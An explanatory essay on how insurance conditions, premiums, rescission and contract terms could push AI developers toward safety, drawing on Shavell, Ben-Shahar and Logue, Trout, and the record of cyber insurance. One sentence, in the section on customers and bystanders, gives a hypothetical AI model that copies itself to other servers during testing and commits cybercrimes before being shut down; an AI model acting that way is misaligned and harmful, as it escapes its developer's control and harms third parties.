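# How insurance cover and contract terms can make AI safety rules binding

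## How a safety rule becomes binding without a regulator

A safety rule is self-enforcing when firms follow it because they would otherwise lose insurance cover, contracts or the ability to operate, even if no regulator acts. The owner of a warehouse keeps the sprinklers working because the fire insurer may otherwise refuse to pay for a fire, and a supplier keeps to a customer's safety standards because the customer would otherwise buy elsewhere. Most safety rules for business come instead from a legislature or a public agency, and firms follow them because an inspector can fine them or shut them down.

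Insurers, economists and AI policy researchers are debating whether the same pressures could hold AI developers and deployers to safety rules. Developers are the companies that build AI models, and deployers are the companies that use those models in their own business or products. The pressure could come through liability insurance or ordinary commercial contracts. A liability insurer promises to pay what the policyholder owes to others it has harmed, up to a limit and usually with legal defence costs, and can attach safety requirements to the policy. A customer can make safety a term of its contract with an AI company.

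A company that breaks a voluntary safety pledge may get bad press, but no insurer stops paying its claims and no customer gains a right to cancel. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of six AI companies signed in September 2026, is such a pledge. It carries no penalties and no agency supervises it, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. It also leaves the signers' commercial incentives unchanged, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The same promise becomes more binding when a company repeats it in a signed insurance application, because a false answer there can void the policy.

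Economists use "self-enforcing" more strictly. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) applied the word to agreements that rest only on each party's interest in continuing. A party stops if it gains more by stopping now than the expected present value of continuing, and no outsider rules on violations or assesses damages. The injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement (Telser, *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, 1987). Insurance and commercial contracts are self-enforcing only in the looser sense that they need no regulator, because an insurer that wants to void a policy or a customer that wants damages may have to go to court.

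### Three routes

The most direct route is loss of cover. An insurer makes a safeguard a condition of cover, meaning the insurer has to pay only if the policyholder keeps the safeguard in place. A firm that drops the safeguard then bears its own losses. How much this matters depends on how badly the firm needs the cover.

A buyer can make a safety rule binding by writing it into the purchase contract. A supplier that breaks the rule is then in breach of contract and loses the business. It may also owe damages or have to honor an indemnity, which is a promise to pay the other party's losses.

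The remaining route starts when no insurer will cover a risk. Lenders, customers and landlords often require proof of insurance before they deal with a firm. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, gives the example of oil tankers, which need liability insurance to dock at nearly all the world's major oil terminals. It adds that business customers routinely refuse suppliers who cannot prove they have the relevant cover, so for many firms an activity nobody will insure is "effectively prohibited". A lack of cover stops careful firms as well as careless ones, and it becomes a safety rule only if some insurer offers cover to firms that meet a standard. This matters for AI because insurers have begun to exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies.

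### One policy from application to claim

Insurance policies are easiest to understand through a case where one failed. In March 2022 International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, applied to the insurer Travelers for cyber insurance. The application asked about multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity a second time, such as with a code sent to a phone. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that most cyber insurers required it by then. The president of ICS signed a statement about the company's use of it. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2022), Travelers said ICS had claimed to require it for email, remote access and reaching its servers. Travelers issued a policy with a $1 million limit.

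Insurers use the answers to such questions to decide whether to sell cover and at what price, and can hold the applicant to them later. Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application*, an insurance broker's commentary on the case, lists other safeguards that cyber insurers ask about, such as regular backups, prompt software updates and limits on who holds administrator rights. Insurers have started to ask about AI too. CSIS reports that underwriters at the insurer Beazley ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. Questions about AI are harder to answer well. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* warns that insurers may not specify whether they mean AI from outside suppliers as well as a firm's own, and that a correct answer can quickly become outdated.

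The insurer then sets a premium, which falls as the policyholder becomes safer if it is based on risk rather than flat. During the policy year the insurer may also inspect or monitor the policyholder. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites nuclear power plant inspections and devices that record how insured motorists drive. (Trout works for a company that insures AI.) Insurers do this because, once the customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps the benefit of every covered loss that does not happen, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

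When inspecting in advance costs too much, an insurer can wait until a claim to check whether the policyholder took the required precautions. In *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, Shavell observes that a policy that pays nothing if the policyholder skipped a required precaution gives the same reason to take care as a risk-based premium does. Exclusions, which remove a kind of loss from cover, work similarly. Shavell expects policies to exclude losses from a firm's deliberate decision to disobey a safety regulation, because covering them would add more to the premium than obeying would cost, and because a firm needs no protection against a choice it controls.

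ICS's policy was to run for one year from April 4, 2022. At the end of a policy year, the insurer can raise the price, add an exclusion or decline to renew. Insurance comes closest to Telser's strict sense when the insurer declines to renew, because it then stops dealing with the customer. The insurer Chubb (2026) told brokers in July 2026 that AI issues "are becoming core renewal conversations".

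In May 2022 ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, hit ICS. ICS reported the attack, and Travelers said its investigation found that ICS had protected only its firewall with multi-factor authentication. Travelers sued in July for rescission, which cancels a policy from the start. In August, before renewal was due, ICS agreed to a court order declaring the policy "null and void, from its inception", which left ICS without cover for any past or future claim.

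Rescission is much harsher than denying one claim, and US insurers can obtain it without proving fraud. Lockton explains that an unintentional concealment can be enough. The concealed fact must matter to the risk the insurer took on, but it need not be related to the loss. The usual test is whether the underwriter would have accepted the applicant knowing the truth. Even a small error can justify rescission. Santiago (2026) reports in *Union Mutual voids two policies over wrong apartment count* that a New York appeals court let an insurer void two commercial policies because the building's owner had listed two apartments instead of three.

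An applicant can lose cover by withholding information as well as by giving a wrong answer. The Legal 500's *California Court Allows Insurer To Rescind Policy* (2026) describes an October 2026 decision in which the California Court of Appeal let an insurer rescind an aircraft policy because the applicant had not disclosed that the plane was bought with embezzled money. The insurer had never asked where the money came from, but the court held that California applicants must volunteer any material fact the insurer has no means of finding out. On that reasoning, a California developer that knew of a serious flaw in its model and did not disclose it might lose its cover too.

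Still, the threat did not make ICS adopt the safeguard. Travelers accepted a signed answer and learned of the gap only after the attack, so the penalty could serve only as a warning to later applicants. If an insurer voids a liability policy after the harm is done, the people the firm has harmed can collect only from the firm's own assets, which may fall far short of what they are owed.

### What care is worth to a firm that cannot pay

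Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what a shortage of assets does to a firm's incentives. In simplified notation, a firm spends c on care. An accident then happens with probability p(c), which falls as c rises, though by less with each further dollar, and the accident does harm L. Suppose the law makes the firm pay for any harm it causes, careful or not (lawyers call this strict liability), and suppose the firm can afford to. It will choose c to minimize

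c + p(c)L.

When a firm's costs include all the harm it causes, it spends on care until the last dollar lowers expected harm by one dollar. That level of spending is therefore also the best for society.

Now let the firm's assets, A, be smaller than L. The most it can lose is A, so it minimizes

c + p(c)A.

Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it has too little to pay for the harm it may cause, so liability deters it too weakly. If its assets are a tenth of the harm, it stops spending on care when one more dollar would still prevent about ten dollars of expected harm. Shavell shows that a firm with low enough assets takes no care at all.

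A hypothetical AI developer with assets of $100 million sells a system that has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident. A safety measure costing $10 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $20 million a year to $5 million, so the measure would save society $15 million a year, $5 million more than it costs. Its value to the developer depends on who would bear the loss, and on what terms.

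| Arrangement | Yearly value of the measure to the firm | Does the firm spend $10 million on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Firm rich enough to pay the full $1 billion | $15 million | Yes |
| $100 million of assets, no cover | about $1.5 million | No |
| $1 billion of cover, risk-based premium | $15 million | Yes |
| $1 billion of cover, flat premium | nothing | No |
| $50 million of cover, risk-based premium | $2.25 million | No |
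| $1 billion of cover, insurer sees half the improvement | $7.5 million | No |
| $30 million customer demands $50 million of cover, and insurers refuse it without the measure | about $31 million | Yes |

Without insurance, the developer expects to lose 2% of $100 million, or $2 million a year. The measure would cost $10 million and cut that expected loss to $0.5 million, saving $1.5 million. The developer would need assets of about $667 million before the measure paid for itself. The $1.5 million is approximate because victims cannot collect money already spent on care, which slightly lowers the effective cost of care for a poor firm. Trout credits the economist T. Randolph Beard with identifying this effect. Here it adds about $50,000 to the saving, and it matters less when accidents are rarer.

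Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care owes nothing, which strengthens the incentive to adopt the measure. If a court would treat the $10 million measure as proper care, adopting it removes the developer's whole expected liability of $2 million. That saving is still far less than the measure's cost, but the asset level at which the measure pays for itself falls from $667 million to $500 million. The developer's limited assets also distort its choice of business. A product that earns $8 million a year looks attractive to a firm that expects to pay $2 million for accidents, even though the expected harm is $20 million.

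### The same measure under different kinds of cover

Suppose the developer holds $1 billion of cover and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. The premium is $20 million without the measure and $5 million with it. Spending $10 million on the measure saves the developer $15 million in premium, so it adopts the measure, just as a firm able to pay for the full harm would. In the formula, the premium p(c)L replaces the liability.

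Getting the developer to buy such a policy is difficult. It would pay a total of $15 million a year with the measure in place, compared with an expected $2 million if it went without insurance. Nine-tenths of any premium for full cover would buy protection against losses that the developer could not have paid. Shavell proves that a risk-neutral firm with assets smaller than the harm buys no cover, and that a risk-averse firm buys it only if its assets exceed a certain level. This is the basis of the argument for compulsory insurance.

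A flat premium creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else pays for the loss. A developer with full cover at a flat premium minimizes c plus a constant, so it spends nothing on precautions. That can be worse than no insurance. If a different measure achieved the same reduction for $1 million a year, an uninsured developer would buy it, because it saves $1.5 million, but a developer with full cover at a flat premium would not. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility that has $200 million of assets and runs a nuclear plant capable of $1 billion of harm. If the law forced it to carry $1 billion of cover and its insurer could not observe its precautions, it might skimp on inspections and training that it would have paid for with its own $200 million at stake.

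Insurers usually answer moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the policyholder. In one of Shavell's examples, a person has a 10% chance of incurring a $100,000 liability, and a $1,000 precaution would reduce that chance to 7%. With full cover, the person skips the precaution. With $60,000 of cover, the person would have to pay the other $40,000, so the precaution saves an expected $1,200 and is worth taking. The insurer can then charge $4,200 for the policy, based on the lower risk. But this remedy depends on the policyholder being able to pay its share. The developer cannot lose more than its $100 million, so no deductible can make the measure worth more than about $1.5 million to it.

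Small policies have a related weakness. CSIS puts the top limits on specialist AI cover at $25 million to $50 million per insured firm. With $50 million of risk-based cover, the measure cuts the developer's premium from $1 million to $250,000. The developer also saves $1.5 million on its own exposure, so the measure is worth $2.25 million to it. In general, the developer's incentive equals the fall in probability multiplied by the sum of its assets and cover, up to the size of the harm. The developer would need about $567 million of cover for the measure to be worth $10 million. A firm may still have good reason to buy $50 million of cover, because real losses come in many sizes and it handles the smaller ones, but it does little for a $1 billion accident.

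Full cover can fail too, if the insurer sees only part of what the developer has done. If it can confirm only half of the improvement, it prices the risk at 1.25% instead of 0.5%, and the premium falls from $20 million to $12.5 million. The developer then turns down a $10 million measure because it would save only $7.5 million in premiums. The measure pays for itself only if the insurer can confirm at least two-thirds of the improvement. How much the insurer can confirm depends on the kind of care. Shavell contrasts safety devices, which an insurer may verify cheaply, with how well a utility trains its operators, which it may be unable to judge. Much of what makes an AI system safer, such as careful testing before release, looks more like operator training.

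An insurer can refuse cover without knowing how far a safety measure cuts the risk, because it only has to check that the measure is in place. Suppose one customer brings the developer $30 million of profit a year and requires proof of $50 million of cover, which every insurer declines to sell unless the measure is in place. If the developer complies, it keeps the $30 million, spends $10 million on the measure, pays a $250,000 premium and expects to lose $500,000 of its own money to accidents, which leaves $19.25 million. If it refuses, it loses the customer and still expects to lose $2 million. The developer therefore adopts the measure, which would have been worth only $2.25 million to it if insurers had only adjusted the premium.

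The same pressure would make a bad rule binding. The developer would accept any demand costing less than about $31 million a year, even one that cost $25 million and prevented $15 million of harm. The arrangement also depends on every insurer requiring the measure. If one sold the $50 million policy for $1 million without asking about safety, the developer could satisfy its customer, skip the measure and be $7.75 million a year better off.

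## The case that insurers can act as safety regulators

If refusing cover can make a bad rule as binding as a good one, much depends on whether insurers have reason to pick good rules. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the American law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that they often do, and compare insurers' work with that of government. A regulator estimates how much harm an activity causes and sets standards to reduce it, and after an accident a court decides who caused it and what they owe. An insurer has to do much the same to stay in business. It estimates losses and sets terms before it sells a policy, and it investigates claims before it pays them.

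They think insurers sometimes do this work better than government, because insurers have more data about losses and, unlike an agency, lose money when they misjudge a risk. Competition should also eliminate wasteful rules. The hypothetical developer's $10 million safety measure prevents $15 million of expected harm a year. An insurer that covers the full $1 billion can require the measure, cut the premium by $15 million and leave the developer $5 million better off. If it required a $25 million measure that prevented the same harm, the developer would be $10 million worse off and would move to a rival insurer.

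This argument weakens when the policy is small. With $50 million of cover, the $10 million measure lowers the premium by only $750,000, so a customer choosing on price would leave the insurer that demands it, and competition would drive out the good rule too. Ben-Shahar and Logue write that "the profit motive is not a panacea" and accept that insurers' incentives will sometimes differ from society's.

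### The insurers' tools

In a shorter version of their article, written for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue explain that a risk-based premium works like a tax on expected harm. It also leaves the policyholder a choice. A homeowner who can fit sprinklers cheaply will take the discount, and one who cannot will pay the higher premium, whereas a building code requires the same of both. Deductibles give policyholders another reason to take care.

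Monitoring often comes with advice. Pollution insurers send engineers to inspect how landfill operators build their sites and dispose of waste, and workplace injury insurers coach employers on training and workplace layout. Insurers can also refuse cover, which is their crudest way to influence safety.

Insurers also promote safety measures that policyholders would not buy often enough on their own. Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps to recover stolen cars. It also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, so the owner who pays for it gets only part of the benefit. An insurer that covers many cars in the same city gets more of the benefit, and auto insurers often give a 20% discount for the device. Ben-Shahar and Logue also report that some environmental insurers offer up to 30% off for joining private schemes with stricter codes than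 the law requires.

The remaining tools affect more than the individual policyholder. Home insurers pay for a research facility that simulates hurricanes to see which construction methods survive. The industry also grades towns on how strict their building codes are and how well they enforce them. Insurers may use these grades to set premiums, which gives residents of a lax town a reason to complain to their officials. Insurers sometimes lobby government directly, as auto insurers did for mandatory airbags.

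### Fires, boilers and cars

Insurers have used these tools for centuries. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded the Philadelphia Contributionship, America's first mutual fire insurer, meaning one owned by its policyholders. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, credit it with encouraging brick construction, spreading fire-prevention practices and improving firefighters' equipment while the city's population grew tenfold. They do not estimate how many fires it prevented. Like LoJack, a brick house also protects the neighbors, and an insurer that covers the whole street gains from the protection of every house.

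Boiler insurers relied more on inspection. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold cover together with regular visits from its own inspectors. Boiler explosions became much rarer over the following century, but state inspection laws and better steel came in during the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to insurers.

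In 1959 auto insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, nearly a decade before the federal government acted on car safety. The institute tests how well cars protect people in a crash and publishes ratings, which help buyers choose and put pressure on manufacturers to improve their designs. Trout argues that insurers were well placed to do this because a few large insurers can coordinate more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers, and because buyers have more reason to trust them than a manufacturer rating its own cars. Trout and his co-authors say the institute contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. The institute's share of that fall is unclear, because the fall began decades before 1959 and had many other causes.

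The results are easier to measure in workplace and fuel-tank insurance. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after US states had made employers liable for workplace injuries and insurers' safety engineers had started work. New machinery may also explain part of the drop. The fuel-tank case is closer to a test, because a Michigan law change moved tank owners from a government fund to private insurers who priced by risk. Accidents fell by more than 20%, according to a study that Ben-Shahar and Logue cite.

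### When prevention outweighs moral hazard

Past successes don't show whether insurance will reduce harm in a new industry, and sceptics can list failures. In December 2025 Trout criticised both sides, himself included, for simply adding examples, and proposed a framework for predicting whether insurance will reduce harm. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which offers insurance for AI, but says he finished the research before joining and the company did not fund it.

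Trout starts with a world without insurance, where liability, customers and self-interest are firms' only reasons to take care. If every firm were rational, well informed and rich enough to pay for the harm it caused, and if courts worked perfectly, firms would take the right amount of care. Insurance could then only make things worse, by adding moral hazard, so it can help only where something has weakened firms' incentive to take care.

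The idea reduces to simple arithmetic. Let e be the ideal level of care and D the amount by which firms fall short of it without insurance. Cover lowers care by a further M, the moral hazard, and the insurer's loss prevention raises it by R. Care with insurance is then

e − D − M + R.

Insurance is better than no insurance if R is larger than M, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect. D limits how much insurance can help, because care beyond e costs more than it saves.

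His first step is therefore to look for whatever is distorting firms' incentives. The main distortions he considers for AI are these:

| Distortion | Effect on a firm's care | What an insurer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment-proofness | The firm ignores harm beyond what it could pay | A premium that reflects the larger harm |
| Racing for market share | Money goes to research that wins customers, and little to rare dangers | A minimum standard for every policyholder |
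| Safety research that rivals can copy | Each firm waits for others to pay for it | One research program on behalf of all policyholders |
| Shared reputation | One firm's accident hurts the whole industry, so each firm bears too little of the cost | Pressure from firms that insure one another |
| Overconfidence | Young firms discount disasters they have never seen | Staff who model rare losses, and a bill every year |
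| Expected bailouts | The firm counts on government to pay for part of a disaster | Private money that pays before the government does |

### Customers and bystanders

Trout expects insurers to do little about ordinary product faults. If a power tool injures its users, customers learn to avoid it, so the manufacturer has a reason to fix it whether or not anyone sues. Companies have a similar reason to fix chatbots that invent facts, because the one that solves the problem will win business. The shortfall D is therefore small. Insurance can still help when buyers cannot judge a product's safety, since an insurer that stands to lose money on the product is a fairly credible judge of it.

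He expects the strongest effect for catastrophes that harm people who are not customers. One of his examples is an AI model that copies itself to other servers while its developer is still testing it and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims never bought anything from the developer, so they cannot punish it by buying elsewhere. The rarity of such disasters makes the problem worse, because managers learn how large a risk is from frequent accidents, and a manager who holds a job for a few years may never see the disaster that better precautions would have prevented.

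The size of the possible loss also changes how insurers behave. When losses are small, an insurer can sell limited policies, wait for claims and adjust its prices. But a single catastrophic claim could threaten the insurer's survival, so it has to study the risk in advance. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention, but the highest limits on specialist AI cover are about half that.

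The evidence for this pattern comes mostly from pollution. Trout reads the studies as showing that insurance reduces oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but has little effect on frequent, minor pollution or even increases it. His framework is a guide to where insurance is most likely to help, but not to how much it would help. He does not try to measure the size of the effects outside pollution, and he calls for more empirical tests of the model.

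### What is wrong with AI companies' incentives

Trout had argued that judgment-proofness, a firm's inability to pay the damages it owes, was the main problem at the companies building the most advanced AI, but he changed his mind on closer study. He takes $20 billion as about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one firm. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025, so they could pay that sum themselves. A startup such as Mistral or Cohere probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors.

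He thinks racing matters more. Companies fund safety work that improves the product, but protection against a rare disaster wins few customers, and a startup that falls behind may not survive long enough to benefit from it. He cites news reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers said safety research deserved more priority. This evidence supports his claim that companies neglect the problem, but not that an insurer would spend the money better.

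Pricing alone would not stop developers from racing, because a developer charged exactly its expected losses would face the same choice between safety and speed as before. An insurer changes the outcome only if it does more, such as requiring a safeguard of every developer it covers or paying for research itself. It has no stake in which developer wins, so it has less reason to give in to competitive pressure. Trout therefore expects insurers to set a minimum level of safety, but not to raise care to the ideal level.

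Overconfidence is another reason to involve insurers. The company most willing to race ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger, Trout argues, whereas insurers have learned to charge more when they are unsure. European rules also require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence. The effect of expected bailouts is harder to judge, since a disaster might lead the government to crack down on the industry instead of rescuing it.

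### Whether insurers can do anything about it

In the second step, Trout examines whether insurers can correct these distortions, looking at the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market.

Large companies are easier for insurers to regulate than consumers are. They keep records that an insurer can examine, and one big policy justifies an inspection that a thousand small ones would not. A handful of AI developers would suit an insurer well for these reasons.

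Some risks are harder for insurers to control than others. Asbestos exposure in the 1950s and 1960s led to huge lawsuits decades later, when higher premiums could no longer change anyone's behavior. Criminals can also respond to cover, as when kidnappers demand more because they know an insurer will pay. When technology changes quickly, last year's precautions are a poor guide. Insurers' incentives also depend on the liability rule. If victims have to prove negligence, an insurer may find it cheaper to help a policyholder win the lawsuit than to prevent the accident, which is the sceptics' main objection. Trout therefore prefers strict liability.

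Trout is less worried that insurers lack data on rare disasters. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 years of reactor operation, which he says turned out to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time estimated once in 20,000 years. Insurers have done much worse with dangers they had not thought of. They lost $32.5 billion in the September 11 attacks, then cut back terrorism cover or stopped selling it.

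Trout favors specialist insurers, and mutuals above all. A mutual's owners are also its customers, so they profit directly from preventing losses and can put pressure on a careless member. American Nuclear Insurers, a specialist but not a mutual, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on the results. It was already insuring plant operators when the Three Mile Island reactor partly melted down in 1979. The nuclear industry then formed its own mutual, and plant safety improved greatly. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals do better, but federal regulation also tightened after the accident.

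Trout disagrees with Ben-Shahar and Logue about market structure. They count on competition, but he argues that an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival, which can charge less because it didn't pay for the improvement. Both points can hold, because competition rewards an insurer for precautions that lower this year's claims but gives it little reason to fund research that every other insurer can use. Trout would accept a single specialist insurer for AI catastrophes, but he warns that under a negligence rule a monopoly might try to keep industry standards low, because courts often judge a firm's care by what its competitors do.

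Trout does not expect the AI insurance market to meet these conditions by itself. Existing policies almost always exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. The largest AI companies can insure themselves through captives, which are insurers that they own and that have little independence from them. He concludes that government would have to require catastrophe cover from an independent insurer.

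### More cover does not have to mean more safety

Other optimists emphasize customers more than government. Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI all promised in 2023 to protect business customers against copyright claims over their AI tools. Smaller companies have bought insurance to make similarly credible promises, and Trout and colleagues argue that this ties safety to sales, because the insurer will require safeguards before selling a policy. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, which writes standards and carries out audits for this market. They admit that insurers still lack good models of the risks from the most advanced systems.

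The same mechanism led the hypothetical developer to adopt a $10 million measure to keep a $30 million customer. But so far it applies mainly to small and medium-sized product faults, where Trout's framework implies the least benefit. He says it is too early to tell whether these policies make companies more careful.

By contrast, Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect worries about insuring AI liability to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Older policies already provide silent cover, because their general wording neither includes nor excludes AI by name. Policies that expressly cover AI losses exist only in "tiny bits", but the two expect them to grow like cyber insurance, now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They advise courts to treat each kind of AI liability separately, so that a difficulty over one kind of loss need not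 affect the rest.

This forecast is about whether cover will be available, and it could come true without making any AI system safer. Trout counts Abraham among those who doubt that insurers can act as regulators. Silent cover does the least for safety because an insurer that has not noticed a risk does not ask about it or charge for it, whereas dedicated cover at least makes the insurer consider AI risks.

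The effect then depends on how the insurer sets its price. Trout concedes that premiums may mostly follow a company's size, its sector and how widely it deploys AI, as he says they do in cyber insurance. Such premiums do not reward a careful company over a careless one of the same size. He argues that they would still do some good, because a company that deploys AI more widely would pay more.

Suppose the law made the hypothetical developer carry $1 billion of cover, and the insurer charged $20 million a year whatever precautions the developer took. If its product earned $8 million a year, the developer would drop it. Society would be better off, because even with the safety measure the product would cost $15 million a year in precautions and expected harm. If the product earned $30 million a year, the developer would pay the premium and keep selling, but it still wouldn't spend $10 million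 on the measure.

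## The case that insurers limit lawsuits and not harm

Sceptics expect most AI insurance premiums to be high enough to keep the insurer solvent but the same whether or not the policyholder takes care. Their main evidence comes from cyber insurance, which pays for data breaches, ransomware and similar losses. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that cyber insurance has helped companies to pay for attacks and to avoid liability for them but has done little to strengthen their security. Schwarcz teaches insurance law at the University of Minnesota, and Wolff teaches cybersecurity policy at Tufts University. They predict the same outcome for AI insurance.

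### Why prevention may not pay

Schwarcz made a more general argument in 2022 with the law professor Kenneth Abraham. They call the idea that insurers work as regulators the "regulation thesis", and they think its supporters give insurers too much credit. In Trout's formula, M is the care that a firm drops once it has cover, and R is the care that its insurer restores. If the insurer restores only most of M, the firm is still less careful than it would be without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz think that insurers' tools rarely achieve more than this. They also object to counting deductibles as a tool, since a deductible is just a part of the loss that nobody has insured. Trout replies that small deductibles can have a large effect on behavior.

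An insurer that paid to find better safeguards would struggle to keep the gains. Suppose it has 1,000 customers, each of whom costs it $50,000 a year in claims. For $15 million it could find out which safeguards work best, and requiring them would cut claims to $40,000 per customer, saving $10 million a year. But the new requirements would appear in its application forms, where brokers and rival insurers could read them. If rivals copied them within a year, competition would push premiums down by the same $10,000 per customer. The insurer would have spent $15 million to earn $10 million, so it does not do the research, even though customers would have saved $10 million in every later year. It may also lose the customers it has made safer, as Trout warned.

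Avraham and Porat (2023) go further in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, suggesting that insurers may want some risks to last because the business cannot exist without them. Their argument is about incentives and doesn't show how often insurers act on them. Insurers also have an incentive to reduce large, unpredictable losses. Trout points out that they have to hold capital against such losses, so reducing them frees money to back more policies.

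### When a lawyer costs less than a safeguard

A liability insurer pays what its customer legally owes, and a firm can reduce what it owes without reducing the harm it does. For example, it could destroy records that show its negligence. Trout, who is more hopeful about insurers than Schwarcz and Wolff are, calls this the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail.

The hypothetical developer from earlier has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident. If it has full cover, and victims have to prove negligence and manage to do so half the time, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. A $2 million safety program that cut the chance of an accident to 1.5% would save the insurer $2.5 million, so it would be worth paying for. But suppose the insurer could also spend $1 million on lawyers who keep damaging documents away from the victims, so that victims win only a quarter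 of the time. That would save it $5 million. The safety program would then save the insurer only $1.25 million, less than it costs. The expected harm would stay at $20 million a year, and the victims would recover half as much as before.

Under strict liability, which Trout prefers, the lawyers would have much less to hide and the safety program would save the insurer $5 million. He adds that courts can hold insurers liable when they take on serious safety work for a customer, which gives them another reason to avoid such work.

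### Two decades of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance grew out of lawsuits over data breaches. In 2002 California passed the first US law requiring companies to report breaches of personal data. People who learned that their data had been stolen began to sue, and insurers offered to cover the legal costs. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 Ponemon Institute study, which found that a breached firm spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs, compared with $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach and $170,000 on notifying people.

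In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped insurance would encourage better computer security, as it had encouraged the use of sprinklers and smoke detectors. Insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked and offer discounts for them. They could also change their requirements every year, while a regulation might take years to pass.

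At least four million US firms had cyber insurance by 2020, double the number four years earlier, according to *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023). But Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers never identified a set of best practices and spread them through discounts. They blame poor data, the difficulty of assessing customers, uncertainty about which safeguards work, and the possibility of a catastrophe that hits many customers at once.

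The data were poor because the law required companies to report thefts of personal information but few other attacks, and most companies kept quiet to protect their reputation and avoid lawsuits. Insurers collected their own claims records, but attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a weak guide to future ones. In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced a surge of ransomware claims that they had not foreseen. They doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). Cyber insurers paid out about 10% of their premiums in claims in the late 1990s, but some reportedly paid out more than 130% during the ransomware surge, according to Team Cymru's podcast *Coalition's Daniel Woods on the attorney-client privilege tactic shaping every IR investigation*. Woods worked on *Lessons Lost* and now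 works for Coalition, a cyber insurer.

Insurers have also found it hard to tell a well-protected company from a badly protected one. They mainly ask companies to fill in long questionnaires about, for example, whether they encrypt their data or use multi-factor authentication. A company can truthfully answer yes and still be exposed if it has set up the encryption badly or forgotten to protect some old accounts. A technical assessment costs more and needs experts whom most insurers do not employ. Brokers and customers push for a quick process, and an insurer that insists on more checks may lose business to one that doesn't.

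Most cyber insurers set premiums by revenue and industry. Two hospitals of the same size pay similar premiums, even if only one has spent heavily on security. That hospital has fewer losses, but much of the saving goes to its insurer. Competition among too many insurers also weakened the incentive to invest in prevention, according to Woods and Böhme in *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response*.

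### Lawyers and the missing reports

Insurers could have learned which safeguards work by studying the attacks they covered. When a company suffers a breach, forensic investigators work out how the attackers got in and what would have stopped them. But in a US lawsuit each side can demand the other's documents, and a report listing what a company did wrong helps people who want to sue it. Communications with a lawyer are usually exempt, and the exemption can extend to experts the lawyer hires to help give legal advice, so lawyers took charge of the investigations.

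Insurers helped to set up this system. A policyholder that discovers an attack calls a hotline, typically run by a law firm, and the lawyers recommend investigators from the insurer's approved list. Woods and colleagues collected the lists of 24 insurers and found that four law firms held 38% of the listings for lawyers. They also interviewed 69 people, including 28 lawyers, 20 investigators and 16 people from the insurance industry.

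Most of the lawyers discouraged formal reports or written advice on how to fix the problem. One said that about 75% of cases produced a written report before a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a breach report, and at most 25% did afterwards. One lawyer explained that when a lawsuit is likely, it is easier to have no report and say "I’m sorry, we don’t have one." Another participant described a long argument over whether a report could state that a server was vulnerable. One of the largest US cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5% of its claims.

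*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) reports that lawyers usually answer insurers' factual questions by phone. One broker said that lawyers would show insurers slides but would not let them take photos. Several insurers complained that the information from these calls was too vague to improve their pricing, and sometimes wrong. An underwriter who had rewritten the company's approach to ransomware after heavy losses in 2020 admitted that the new approach came "from my understanding and not from real data".

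Most insurers put up with this because they also pay for the lawsuits. A report that helped an insurer price next year's policies could also help a plaintiff win a claim that the insurer would have to settle. Some insurers feared losing customers if they demanded reports, and others admitted they would not know what to do with them. Similarly, in the example of the developer, legal protection makes safety work less valuable to the insurer.

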